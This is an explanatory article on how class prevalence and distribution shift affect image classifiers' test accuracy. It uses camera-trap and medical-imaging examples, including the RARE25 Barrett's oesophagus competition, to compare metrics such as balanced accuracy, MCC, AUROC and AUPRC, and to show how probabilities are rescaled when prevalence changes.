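# Distribution shift in image classifiers: how high test accuracy can reflect base rates

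## What does an image classifier's test accuracy measure?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as fox or no fox, benign mole or melanoma, or a thousand kinds of object. Developers usually judge a classifier by its test accuracy, the share of a held-back set of pictures that it labels correctly. It is easy to read too much into this figure. A classifier can score highly because most of the test pictures belong to a common class, or because they show objects in their usual surroundings and pose, and it may then do badly when the pictures change. Distribution shift is the term for any such difference between training and use, whether in the kinds of images or in their frequencies.

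### From pixels to a label

A digital picture is a grid of numbers, one per pixel in greyscale and three per pixel in colour. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) uses a practice collection of 28-by-28-pixel clothing photos, so its simplest classifier takes in 784 numbers per photo. The classifier uses a formula with adjustable weights to turn those numbers into one score for each class. A step called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Scores of 2 for "fox", 1 for "badger" and 0 for "empty" become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier outputs the class with the highest probability, in this case "fox".

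Accuracy depends only on the classifier's final label, so a correct "fox" label counts the same whether its score was 0.99 or barely higher than the next class's score.

Training adjusts the classifier's weights using images that people have labelled correctly. It minimises a quantity that changes more smoothly than accuracy, typically the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. Training doesn't maximise accuracy directly because a tiny change to the weights usually leaves every predicted label the same, so the accuracy doesn't show which way to adjust them.

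### Holding some images back

Accuracy on the training images is weak evidence of how well a classifier will do on new ones. If every training image is unique, a program can score 100% by memorising the answers and still only be able to guess at the next image. Developers therefore split their labelled images, and Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) describe the usual three sets in *Causality matters in medical imaging*: a training set for fitting the weights, a validation set for monitoring progress during training, and a test set that stays untouched until training is over.

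The simplest way to split the images is to shuffle them, then put most in one set and the rest in another. Shuffling makes the two sets alike, on average, in every respect, including ones nobody thought about. If a tenth of the photos show a fox, roughly a tenth of each set will. If most of those foxes are standing on the same woodland path, that will be true in both sets. MIT's lecture notes *Class Imbalance, Outliers, and Distribution Shift* recommend going further with a stratified split, which deliberately matches the class proportions.

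The test is fair because its images resemble the training images, but this resemblance also limits the test. A rule such as "if the photo shows a path, the animal is a fox" that works on the training images will work just as well on the test images.

A random split can make the training and test sets too alike. A camera trap, a wildlife camera triggered by movement, takes bursts of near-identical frames seconds apart, and a random split scatters each burst across both sets. Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, avoided this by clustering 48,364 British camera-trap images into 27,357 groups of related frames and assigning each whole group to one set. In *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of photos of data-centre hardware, a random split would leave 75% of the test images with a near-duplicate in the training set, so a good part of the test would come close to checking whether the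 classifier remembers its training images. With a split by group, no test image has a near-duplicate in the training set.

### Counting the right answers

In an invented example, a ranger wants to find the photos of foxes among thousands taken by a camera beside a woodland path. A classifier labels each photo "fox" or "no fox". The test set has 1,000 photos, 100 of which show a fox. The confusion matrix is a table that sorts these photos into four cells, according to whether each photo shows a fox and which label the classifier gave it.

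| | Classifier answers "fox" | Classifier answers "no fox" |
|---|---|---|
| Photo shows a fox (100) | 60 true positives | 40 false negatives |
| Photo shows no fox (900) | 18 false positives | 882 true negatives |

Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of photos. Here that is (60 + 882) / 1,000, or 94.2%. The same definition works for any number of classes.

Prevalence, or base rate, is the share of images that belong to a given class. For foxes it is (60 + 40) / 1,000, or 10%, regardless of what the classifier predicts. This figure describes the photos and doesn't measure how common foxes are in the wild. In *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty*, Hockerts, Stewart and colleagues (2026) attribute unequal class sizes in ecological images both to how abundant each species is and to how easily a camera detects it. Cameras can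 also be triggered by things like moving branches, and according to *The iWildCam 2021 Competition Dataset* (2021), up to 70% of the photos at a given location may contain no animal.

Photos with no fox in them account for 882 of the 942 correct answers behind the classifier's 94.2% accuracy. The classifier missed 40 of the 100 foxes. Because overall accuracy can be high even when a classifier does poorly on one class, other measures score each class separately.

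### What the score estimates

The ranger doesn't care about those 1,000 photos as such. The useful question is how often the classifier will be wrong on the photos still to come, and the test error (here 5.8%) serves as an estimate of that. In symbols, the test error is

(1/n) Σ 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ],

where f(xᵢ) is the label that the classifier gives to image i, yᵢ is the correct label, and the bracket counts 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The target is the average of the same quantity over every image that the source could ever supply.

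Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out three conditions for treating test accuracy as an estimate of a classifier's accuracy on new images from the same distribution. The test images must not have influenced the classifier, they must be independent draws from one fixed distribution (the "i.i.d." assumption), and there must be enough of them.

The typical sampling error in test accuracy is √(ε(1 − ε)/n), where ε is the true error rate and n is the number of independent test images. For the fox camera, this is about 0.7 percentage points, so accuracy on further photos from the same source probably lies within 1.5 points of 94.2%. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many photos. For the least favourable case, an error rate near one half, *Dive into Deep Learning* gives a rule of thumb of about 10,000 images to get within one point with 95% confidence.

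Independence is harder to achieve. If the ranger's 1,000 photos are really 200 visits of five frames each, they provide closer to 200 photos' worth of evidence, and the margin of error is wider than the formula gives. Similarly, the 20,212 images in Fergus's main evaluation came from 5,579 sequences, and the only three red-squirrel images all came from the same sequence. Fergus therefore calculated the uncertainty by resampling whole sequences rather than single frames.

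Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that nobody can directly test the i.i.d. assumption, which requires a fixed distribution. The assumption guides data collection and limits the population to which the score applies. Their account of ImageNet, a collection of web photos sorted into 1,000 classes, shows how narrow that population can be. Researchers competed on ImageNet for years, which raised a worry that they had tuned their classifiers to the test set. Recht and colleagues therefore rebuilt the test set in 2019, copying the original collection procedure as closely as they could. Classifiers did about 11 to 14% worse on the new images, though their ranking held. The newer, more accurate classifiers lost less, which one would not expect after years of tuning to the test set. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to subtle differences in how the two sets of images were produced. The original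 scores therefore applied to a much narrower population than web photos of the same 1,000 classes gathered in the same way.

### How the images can change

P(x, y) is how often each image x occurs with each correct label y. A distribution shift is any difference in P(x, y) between training and use. P(x, y) equals both P(y) × P(x given y), the frequency of each class times how often each image occurs within that class, and P(x) × P(y given x), the frequency of each image times how often each label is correct for it. In most standard kinds of shift, one of these factors changes while the other factor in the same product stays the same.

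Suppose a fox makes its den near the path, and half of all photos now show a fox. The classifier still finds 60% of the foxes and gets 98% of the other photos right, so its accuracy is now 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 98%, which is 79%. That is 15 points lower than before, though the classifier is no worse at recognizing either kind of photo. If the foxes had all left instead, accuracy would have risen to 98%. A change in how often each class appears, without a change in what each class looks like, is called prevalence shift or label shift.

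Changes in class frequency that large are realistic. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) followed 546 cameras through successive intervals of about a month or more. For each camera, they added up the sizes of the changes in every class's share from one interval to the next, then averaged these totals over the intervals. The hypothetical jump from 10% foxes to 50% would score 0.8 (0.4 for "fox" and 0.4 for "no fox"). One real camera averaged 0.77 and another 0.12, so the size of the changes depends heavily on the camera's location.

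The appearance of images can change too. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs and is then tested on cartoons. This is usually called covariate shift, where the images change but the correct label for any given image does not. In medicine, it comes from new scanners, imaging protocols and patient populations, as *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) notes. In wildlife photos, moving the camera can be enough to cause it. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained a classifier on photos from some camera locations in the American Southwest. It got 21% wrong on photos taken at those locations on other days, and 41% wrong at new locations in the same region. The overall mix of species was similar in the two tests, so Beery and colleagues thought a change in class frequencies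 was an unlikely explanation.

A less noticeable shift is a change in the mix of subgroups within the data. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) expresses this as a weighted sum of subgroup distributions in which only the weights change. Suppose 80 of the ranger's 100 foxes were photographed by day and 20 at night, in grainy infrared. The classifier found 56 of the daytime foxes (70%) and 4 of the night-time ones (20%), for the total of 60 in the table. In winter the proportions reverse, with 20 foxes by day and 80 at night. The classifier now finds 14 of the daytime foxes and 16 of the night-time ones, or 30 in all. Prevalence is still 10%, and night-time foxes look the same as before. If nothing else changes, accuracy falls from 94.2% to 91.2%, while the number of foxes found drops by half.

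Finally, the meaning of a label can change even when the pictures don't. This is called concept shift. Castro and colleagues call the medical version annotation shift, and give the example of an international project whose hospitals use slightly different grading scales, so the same scan would get different labels in different places. Fergus's results show a similar problem. DeepFaune, a French classifier for European animals, labels any squirrel "squirrel", but British conservationists need to know whether it is a native red or an invasive grey. For the same photos and the same answers from the classifier, DeepFaune's accuracy was 56.5% when Fergus required the exact species and 91.4% when Fergus accepted DeepFaune's own coarser categories.

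Distribution shifts in practice usually involve several changes at once. *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022) compares skin photos from clinics in the United States with photos from a remote dermatology service in Australia and New Zealand. The two collections differed in cameras, patient demographics, season and disease prevalence. If accuracy falls between two such collections, the fall alone isn't enough to identify which difference caused it.

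### Three frequencies behind a high score

Much of a classifier's accuracy can come from whatever is common in the images, and "common" can mean several things that need different remedies.

Most simply, test accuracy can reflect how common a class is. On the ranger's test set, answering "no fox" every time scores 90%. Classes are also imbalanced at the cameras Jeon and colleagues studied, where the two most common classes make up about 71% of a camera's images on average.

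Test accuracy can also reflect how common a setting or pose is within a class. Most photographs of cows show them on grass. Beery and colleagues tested a commercial recognition service on pictures of cows. For cows on an Alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For cows on a beach, its top five labels included water, beach and seashore, but not cow. Grass here is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being part of what the label means. Balancing the number of images per class does not change how common a setting is within each class. Beery and colleagues observe that the standard collections of the time were balanced in this way and could still be strongly biased in context. They also observe that human photographers favour subjects that are well lit, in focus and in the middle of the frame.

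The last is how common a detail is for a given subject. For example, nearly all dogs have four legs. This matters for systems that answer questions about pictures, and balancing the answers and backgrounds in a test doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a test asks how many legs an animal has, using equal numbers of dogs, hens and ants, each photographed against the same range of backgrounds. "Four", "two" and "six" are each correct a third of the time, and the background doesn't help predict the answer. A system that identifies the animal and ignores its legs will still score close to 100%. Distinguishing it from a system that counts legs requires photos of exceptions, such as a three-legged dog.

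## How can a classifier score high while missing the rare class?

Barrett's oesophagus is a change in the lining of the lower gullet that can follow years of acid reflux. It raises the risk of cancer, so patients have regular endoscopies, in which a doctor inspects the lining through a camera. The doctor looks for neoplasia, which is early cancer or abnormal growth that may turn into it (both called "cancer" below). Far fewer than one patient in a hundred develops cancer in a given year, so almost all of the images are normal.

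A competition called RARE25 tested software that flags images that may show cancer. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition and the teams' submissions. The organisers released 3,095 labelled images, 158 of which showed cancer. SAINTS, a team from the University of York, trained its classifier on four-fifths of these images and tested it on the rest. The team reported an accuracy of 97.25%, a recall of 0.656 (the share of cancer images that the classifier found) and a precision of 0.778 (the share of its "cancer" labels that were right).

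The counts in this table are a reconstruction. They are whole numbers that reproduce all three of the team's figures.

| | Classifier answers "cancer" | Classifier answers "no cancer" |
|---|---|---|
| Image shows cancer (32) | 21 | 11 |
| Image shows no cancer (587) | 6 | 581 |

So a classifier with 97% accuracy missed a third of the cancers.

### Accuracy as a weighted average

Specificity is the share of the normal images that the classifier correctly leaves alone, here 581/587, or 0.990. If π is the prevalence of cancer in the test set, then a share π of the images show cancer, and the classifier gets a fraction of those right equal to its recall. The remaining 1 − π are normal, and it gets a fraction of those right equal to its specificity. Adding the two gives

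accuracy = π × recall + (1 − π) × specificity.

For SAINTS, π is 32/619, or 0.052, and the sum is 0.052 × 0.656 + 0.948 × 0.990 = 0.973. Recall has a weight of about 5% in this average, and specificity about 95%. Finding every cancer would have raised the classifier's accuracy by only 1.8 points, and finding none would have lowered it by 3.4 points, to a still high 93.9%.

Judging an accuracy figure requires knowing what a program could score without looking at the image. The simplest such program always predicts the most common class. Its recall is 0 and its specificity is 1, so its accuracy is 1 − π, which is 94.8% on these images. SAINTS beat that by 2.4 points, or 15 images. Those 15 are the 21 cancers that the classifier found, which the simple program misses, minus the 6 images it wrongly flagged as cancer, which the simple program gets right. When the class of interest is the rarer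 one, a classifier is more accurate than the simple program only if its true positives outnumber its false positives, which means its precision is above one half.

Another program that ignores the image guesses in proportion to prevalence, answering "cancer" at random 5.2% of the time. It is right when it labels a cancer image "cancer" or a normal image "normal", so its expected accuracy is π² + (1 − π)², or 90.2% here. Its recall and precision are both 5.2%. A fair coin would score 50% at any prevalence. The constant answer is the right baseline for accuracy because no rule that ignores the image can do better. SAINTS's classifier appears to gain 47 points over a coin toss, but the constant answer gains nearly all of them without using the image.

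Baselines matter even more when people compare accuracy figures from different datasets. Klingwort, Leach and Burger (2026), in *Performance of models for monitoring sustainable development goals from remote sensing*, pooled 86 accuracy figures from 20 studies, mostly of programs that classify satellite images. The average was 90%. They tried to explain the differences between studies using 14 features, such as the number of classes and the resolution of the images. Only the share of the most common class helped, and it accounted for 61% of the variation between studies. Twenty studies are too few to rule out the other 13 features. But the effect of the most common class is what we would expect from the formula, and it means that differences in accuracy between those studies would largely reflect differences between their datasets.

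### The same classifier with fewer cancers

The RARE25 organisers took one cancer image per 100 normal ones as realistic for routine check-ups. That is about 1%, a fifth of the prevalence in SAINTS's test set. If this prevalence shift is the only change, recall and specificity stay put, and the formula gives the new accuracy. Precision also follows from them:

precision = π × recall / [π × recall + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)].

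Among 10,000 images at 1% prevalence, 100 show cancer. The classifier finds 66 of them and raises about 101 false alarms on the 9,900 normal images, so its precision is 39%, half of what SAINTS reported. Its accuracy rises to 98.6%, but always answering "no cancer" now scores 99%, and that constant answer is more accurate than the classifier at any prevalence below about 1.5%. Few doctors would replace the classifier with it on those grounds, because accuracy counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad.

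At 50% prevalence, accuracy falls to 82.3% and precision rises to 98%. A developer who tested this classifier on equal numbers of cancer and normal images could truthfully report that 98 of every 100 alarms were correct, but most of its alarms would be wrong in a clinic where cancer is rare.

These projections rest on few images. With only 32 cancers in the test, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 48% to 80%. There were also only six false alarms. With three, the projected precision at 1% prevalence would be 56%, and with twelve it would be 24%.

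The precision formula is simple, but people rarely check it against a real deployment. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) did so with financial data rather than images. Its detector used price movements to identify when official economic news came out, and the official release times showed which detections were real. The detector was run on three pools of candidate times. Precision was 100% in the pool where every candidate was a real announcement, 91% where 82% were real, and 18% where only about 10% were real. Someone who averaged the first two results would have expected a precision of about 96% in the last pool. The formula gives 17.7%, using the detector's recall in that pool and its false positive rate.

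Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2021), in *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics*, warn against carrying a precision figure from one population to another without correcting for prevalence. The problem usually arises with case-control studies, in which researchers collect a group of patients and a group of healthy people in whatever ratio is convenient.

### Scores that allow for imbalance

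Researchers have proposed many replacements for accuracy and often choose among them by habit. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2023) reports the reasons that organisers of 138 biomedical image competitions gave for their choice of metrics. In 24% of the competitions, they cited common practice in the field.

Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, so each class counts equally however many images it has. For SAINTS it is (0.656 + 0.990)/2, or 0.82. A classifier that gives every image the same label scores 0.5, as does random guessing on average. Balanced accuracy is the accuracy the classifier would have at 50% prevalence.

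The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 0.71 in this case. It leaves out the 581 normal images that the classifier got right, so a large number of easy normal images can't inflate it. But it depends on which class is treated as positive. If "no cancer" were the positive class, the same table would give an F1 score of 0.99.

Cohen's kappa corrects accuracy for the agreement expected by chance. SAINTS's classifier labeled 27 of the 619 images as cancer, and its accuracy was 97.3%. If it had assigned those 27 labels at random, its average accuracy would have been 90.9%. Kappa is the classifier's gain over that chance accuracy divided by the largest possible gain, (0.973 − 0.909)/(1 − 0.909), or 0.70.

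The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between the true labels and the predicted ones when both are coded as 0 and 1. With TP, TN, FP and FN for the four counts in the table, it is

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

For SAINTS this is also 0.70. A perfect classifier scores 1 and random guessing averages 0. If a classifier always gives the same answer, the formula gives 0/0. Chicco and Jurman (2020) use a limiting argument to set the value at 0 in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*.

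The next table shows how the scores of SAINTS's classifier would change with the prevalence of cancer in the test set if its recall and specificity stayed the same.

| | 1% prevalence | 5.2% (SAINTS's test) | 50% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of always answering "no cancer" | 99.0% | 94.8% | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 98.6% | 97.3% | 82.3% |
| Precision | 39% | 78% | 98% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
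| F1 score | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| MCC | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

Only balanced accuracy stays the same. This stability is useful, but it also means that balanced accuracy doesn't reflect the fact that most of the alarms are false at 1% prevalence.

In *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021) describe a classifier with a recall of 0.99 and a specificity of 0.95 for a condition that affects 1 in 1,000. Its balanced accuracy is 0.97, but only about 2% of its positive predictions are correct, and its MCC is 0.14. They point out that a high MCC guarantees high recall, specificity, precision and negative predictive value (the share of negative predictions that are correct). High balanced accuracy guarantees high recall and specificity but only one of the other two, and you can't tell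 which without knowing the prevalence.

A drawback of MCC is that it depends on the dataset as well as the classifier. Chicco and colleagues show this with another invented pair. Classifier A has a recall and specificity of 0.7, and its MCC is 0.4 on a balanced dataset. Classifier B has a recall and specificity of 0.8, but its MCC is 0.3 on a dataset with 5% prevalence. B is better at recognising both classes but gets the lower score. They therefore concede that balanced accuracy, or a rescaled version of it, is the better choice in three cases: when the prevalence in the test set is unrepresentative, when comparing classifiers tested on different datasets, and when measuring how close a classifier is to guessing.

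Those concessions apply to much of medical imaging, where Chicco and colleagues observe that the prevalence in a test set is often arbitrary. SAINTS has an MCC of 0.70 on a test set with 5.2% prevalence, but its MCC would be 0.50 in a clinic with 1% prevalence. Chicco and Jurman left Cohen's kappa out of their comparison partly because it is so sensitive to the number of images in each class and the number the classifier assigns to each, but MCC changes almost as much in the table above. When the test set doesn't match the place of use, recall and specificity are more useful than any single score, because anyone who knows the local prevalence can calculate the other scores from them.

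### Moving the threshold

These scores are calculated from the classifier's final labels. The classifier labels an image "cancer" when the probability it assigns to cancer reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold detects more cancers but also produces more false alarms, so the same trained classifier can have different recall and specificity depending on the threshold.

The RARE25 organisers asked for precision at 90% recall, reasoning that a screening tool must miss very little. SAINTS had to lower its threshold to 0.0078 to reach that recall on its own test images, so even a 1% predicted chance of cancer triggered an alarm. Precision fell from 0.778 to 0.089. If the classifier found 29 of the 32 cancers at this setting, the fewest that would reach 90%, it must have flagged about 326 images, 297 of them normal. That is eight more cancers found than at the higher threshold, but about 291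 more false alarms. Accuracy would be about 52%, far below that of always answering "normal", although the classifier would miss only three cancers.

The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate (1 − specificity) as the threshold moves. The area under it, AUROC, is a popular summary of performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen cancer image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking, and it doesn't depend on prevalence.

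The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall instead. The area under that curve, AUPRC, is roughly the average of the precision values at the thresholds just low enough to catch each cancer in turn. Since precision depends on prevalence, AUPRC does too, and for random scores it is about equal to the prevalence. *CODE-II* (2025), which presents a large collection of heart recordings, therefore describes an AUPRC of 0.60 for a condition with 5% prevalence as 12 times better than chance. Such ratios also need care because the highest possible ratio is 1 divided by the prevalence, which is 20 at 5% prevalence and only 2 at 50%.

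AUROC depends only on how a classifier ranks the images, so it can be high even if the classifier never gives a positive answer. In *MIRROR*, Nagarajan and Venkatapathy (2026) trained a chest X-ray classifier to detect 14 findings and tested it on 12,000 images. Its AUROC averaged 0.729, but at the standard threshold of 0.5 it gave no positive answers for 11 of the 14 findings. One of these was an enlarged heart, which had a prevalence of 2.7%. The classifier had learned to rank the images for this finding, with an AUROC of 0.830 and an AUPRC 6.8 times the chance level, but none of its probabilities crossed the threshold. Its accuracy for the finding must therefore have been 97.3%, which is what any classifier would get by answering no for every image.

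The same X-ray classifier had a Brier score of 0.045. This is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the true label, so lower is better. A program that ignores the image and always outputs the prevalence as its probability would have scored 0.047, only slightly worse.

### The results on the hidden test set

Eleven teams from seven countries made final submissions to RARE25, which allowed one per team. The organisers ran the submissions on 26,408 unreleased images from 12 medical centres, whereas the training images came from two. Cancer appeared in 3,232 of the test images, or 12%, much more often than in routine check-ups. To correct for this, the organisers kept all 23,176 normal images and drew a random sample of about 232 cancer images, giving a ratio of 100 normal images to each cancer image. They repeated the draw 1,000 times and took the median score.

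The winning team, IMSY from the German Cancer Research Center, combined 40 models and adjusted their outputs for the expected 1% prevalence. Its precision at 90% recall was the highest of any team at 0.035, or about 28 false alarms for every correct detection.

On the full hidden test set, where prevalence was 12%, the same IMSY submission had a precision of 0.320 at 90% recall. That implies a false positive rate of about 27%, which would give a precision of 0.033 with 100 normal images per cancer. So prevalence alone explains nearly all of the ninefold drop. A reader would hardly guess from IMSY's AUROC of 0.920 on the full test set that the classifier flags more than a quarter of normal images when set to find 90% of the cancers.

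The change in prevalence explains only part of the drop in precision between development and the final test. A South Korean team, AJLG_ETRI, averaged a precision of 0.25 at 90% recall on held-out parts of the public images. Going from 5% prevalence in development to 1% in the final test should have cut this to about 0.06, but no team reached 0.04. AJLG_ETRI had also used this score to decide when to stop training, which would have made its estimate too high.

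AUROC is useful here because it doesn't depend on prevalence. The University of Tokyo team (UT) averaged an AUROC of 0.946 on held-out public images but got 0.771 on a separate development set. The drop must come from chance or from a change in the images themselves. Jaspers and colleagues take it as a sign of how hard it is for a classifier to generalise to other centres and imaging conditions. They also mention that some training images had compression artefacts that the test images lacked.

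The organisers computed precision at whatever threshold gave 90% recall on the test images, which they could find because they knew which images showed cancer. A hospital has to fix its threshold beforehand. If its images differ from the ones used to set the threshold, its recall may be well below 90%, and the competition's main score would not show this.

### The dispute over AUROC and AUPRC

Many researchers hold that AUPRC is the better summary when one class is rare. Chicco and Jurman advise people who have no fixed threshold to look at both AUROC and AUPRC and to concentrate on AUPRC. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) gives the usual reason. The false positive rate divides false alarms by the number of normal cases, so when normal cases are very common, many false alarms still produce a low rate and a flattering ROC curve. Precision is the share of alarms that are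 correct, so those false alarms lower it. *VAE-Inf* (2026), a paper on methods for imbalanced data, makes a similar point, which it credits to a 2015 paper by Saito and Rehmsmeier. It adds that a large improvement in finding the rare class may barely change AUROC.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reject this as a general rule in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. They begin by writing both areas in terms of the same quantity. Take each cancer image in turn, set the threshold at its score, and note the false positive rate. Then

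AUROC = 1 − average of (false positive rate),

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of (false positive rate / share of all images above the threshold).

Apart from the constant 1 − π, the only difference is the division by the fraction of images above the threshold. That fraction is smaller at high thresholds than at low ones, so dividing by it makes false positives count for more at high thresholds. AUPRC therefore gives the most weight to the top of the ranking, whatever the prevalence.

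In an invented example, ten images are ranked from highest score to lowest, with two cancers in second and seventh place. AUROC is 0.625 and AUPRC is 0.39. Swapping either cancer with the normal image just above it raises AUROC to 0.688. AUPRC rises to 0.64 if the cancer in second place moves up, but only to 0.42 if the one in seventh place does. McDermott and colleagues prove that this pattern always holds for swaps between neighbours in the ranking.

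The choice between AUROC and AUPRC should depend on which mistakes matter. If a laboratory can test only the few most promising drug molecules, errors among the highest-scoring molecules matter most, and McDermott and colleagues recommend AUPRC. In cancer screening, the threshold will be low because missing a cancer is so serious. The cancers most likely to be missed are those with low scores, to which AUPRC gives the least weight, so McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC. They also recommend it for comparing classifiers when nobody yet knows how they will be used.

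McDermott and colleagues also object that choosing classifiers by AUPRC will tend to favour the group in which the condition is more common, because the highest scores will mostly belong to that group. In one simulation, the condition affected 5% of one group and 1% of the other. At each step, they shuffled the ranking slightly in 15 random ways and kept the version that did best on the chosen metric. Selecting by AUROC improved the ranking within both groups, while selecting by AUPRC improved it for the 5% group and made it worse for the 1% group. The evidence from real data is weaker. On four datasets of tables rather than images, the results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences, and AUPRC's bias towards the group with the higher prevalence grew as the prevalences diverged.

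Critics complain that AUROC looks too good when cancers are rare. McDermott and colleagues reply that this is a problem of communication, since a score that is high for every classifier can still rank them correctly. That is a fair answer for a researcher choosing between two classifiers, but it doesn't help a hospital that sees "0.92" in a brochure. Much of the disagreement comes from failing to separate comparisons between classifiers from judgments of a single one. The claim that AUPRC is better under imbalance has also spread with little scrutiny. Of the 424 papers McDermott and colleagues found making it, 167 cited nothing in support and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim.

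RARE25 provides a small test of the argument because its organisers ranked the teams by all three scores at 100 to 1. By precision at 90% recall, IMSY came first in 60.0% of the 1,000 random draws and UT in 30.0%. The AUROC ranking was almost the same, with 60.4% and 33.5%. By AUPRC, UT came first in 58.0% of the draws and a Korean team, MEDAI, in 40.2%, while IMSY hardly ever did. Ranking by AUROC thus put first the team that did best at the high recall a screening programme needs, and ranking by AUPRC did not, as McDermott and colleagues' analysis would suggest. This is only one competition, and the AUPRC ranking also depended on the mix of images. On the full test set, at 12% prevalence, IMSY had the highest AUPRC as well, at 0.822. A hospital could not have learned from either area that it should expect 28 false alarms for each cancer found, so Jaspers and colleagues want every such evaluation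 to report precision at the recall the clinic requires, with its margin of error.

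## When is it a mistake for a classifier to use base rates?

Prevalence also influences which label a classifier gives, because training builds the class frequencies of the training images into the classifier's probabilities. This often makes the classifier more accurate, but the most probable label for the same photo can differ between clinics with different prevalence.

### How class frequency enters the probabilities

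In an invented example, a clinic photographs 1,000 moles, of which 50 are melanomas and 950 are benign. Ragged borders appear on 20% of the melanomas and 2% of the benign moles, so they are 10 times as common on melanomas. Ten melanomas and 19 benign moles therefore have ragged borders, and the probability that a mole with a ragged border is a melanoma is 10/29, or about 34%. If the clinic had photographed 500 of each kind, 100 melanomas and 10 benign moles would have ragged borders, and the probability would be 100/110, or about 91%.

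Bayes' rule is the general form of this calculation:

P(y given x) = P(y) × P(x given y) / P(x).

With two classes it is easier to work in odds:

odds of melanoma given the image = prior odds of melanoma × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds come from the prevalence of melanoma, so at 5% prevalence they are 1 to 19. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often such an image occurs among melanomas than among benign moles. Multiplying the prior odds by a likelihood ratio of 10 gives posterior odds of 10 to 19.

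Minimising the usual negative-logarithm loss makes a classifier follow this rule, so nobody has to program it in. If a classifier gives the same probability *p* of melanoma to all 29 ragged moles, its total loss on them is −10 log *p* − 19 log(1 − *p*), which is smallest when *p* is 10/29. The classifier therefore labels a ragged mole "benign" if it learned from the first collection and "melanoma" if it learned from the second.

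"Benign" is the right answer for the first clinic if the aim is to make as few errors as possible. Calling all 29 ragged moles benign produces 10 errors, while calling them all melanomas produces 19. This holds as long as new moles arrive in the same proportions. At 5% prevalence, "melanoma" is more likely to be correct only when the evidence favours it by more than 19 to 1. For the enlarged hearts in the previous section, with a prevalence of 2.7%, the threshold is 36 to 1. This helps explain how the X-ray classifier could rank those images fairly well and still never give a positive answer.

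### Unequal costs and uninformative images

Making the fewest errors is a poor aim when one kind of error is much worse than the other. Suppose that missing a melanoma costs ten times as much as an unnecessary biopsy. Calling the 29 ragged moles benign then costs 10 × 10 = 100 units, and calling them melanomas costs 19. In general, "melanoma" is the cheaper answer whenever its probability exceeds

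cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss),

which here is 1/11, or 9%. The classifier's 34% was correct, and the mistake would lie in using a threshold of 50%.

Expected cost is the average cost per image:

expected cost = π × (1 − recall) × cost of a miss + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity) × cost of a false alarm.

If both costs are 1, expected cost is the ordinary error rate. If each cost is inversely proportional to the prevalence of its class, expected cost measures the same thing as balanced accuracy. So at 5% prevalence, choosing a classifier by balanced accuracy implicitly treats a missed melanoma as 19 times as bad as a false alarm. *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (Menon et al., 2020) shows that the best rule for balanced accuracy picks the class under which the image is most likely, ignoring prevalence. Ignoring base rates is therefore no more neutral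 than using them, because it amounts to choosing particular costs.

Base rates also mislead people who use accuracy to measure how well a classifier recognizes what is in an image. If 100 photos from the first clinic were too blurred to carry any information, the classifier would sensibly answer "benign" every time and get about 95 right.

### Rescaling the probabilities

The classifier's probabilities were correct in both of those cases, but they become wrong when prevalence changes. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) imagine a pneumonia classifier trained on chest X-rays from a year when 0.1% of patients had the disease. The following January it flags 5% of patients. Lipton and colleagues suspect that the true rate is even higher, because a classifier trained when pneumonia was rare will underestimate its probability in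 doubtful cases.

If the new prevalence is known, the correction is simple. In 2002 Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derived it by writing Bayes' rule once for the old conditions and once for the new ones. They assumed that P(x given y) is the same in both, which lets it cancel. With pᵢ for the classifier's probability for class i, πᵢ for the old prevalence and π′ᵢ for the new one,

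corrected probability of class i = (π′ᵢ/πᵢ) pᵢ / Σⱼ (π′ⱼ/πⱼ) pⱼ.

For the ragged mole, moving from 5% to 50% prevalence multiplies the melanoma probability of 0.345 by 10 and the benign probability of 0.655 by 0.526. The results are 3.45 and 0.345, and dividing the first by their sum gives 91%, as before. The effect can be large when a class was very rare. If the prevalence of pneumonia rises from 0.1% to 5%, an X-ray that the classifier scores at 5% should get 73%.

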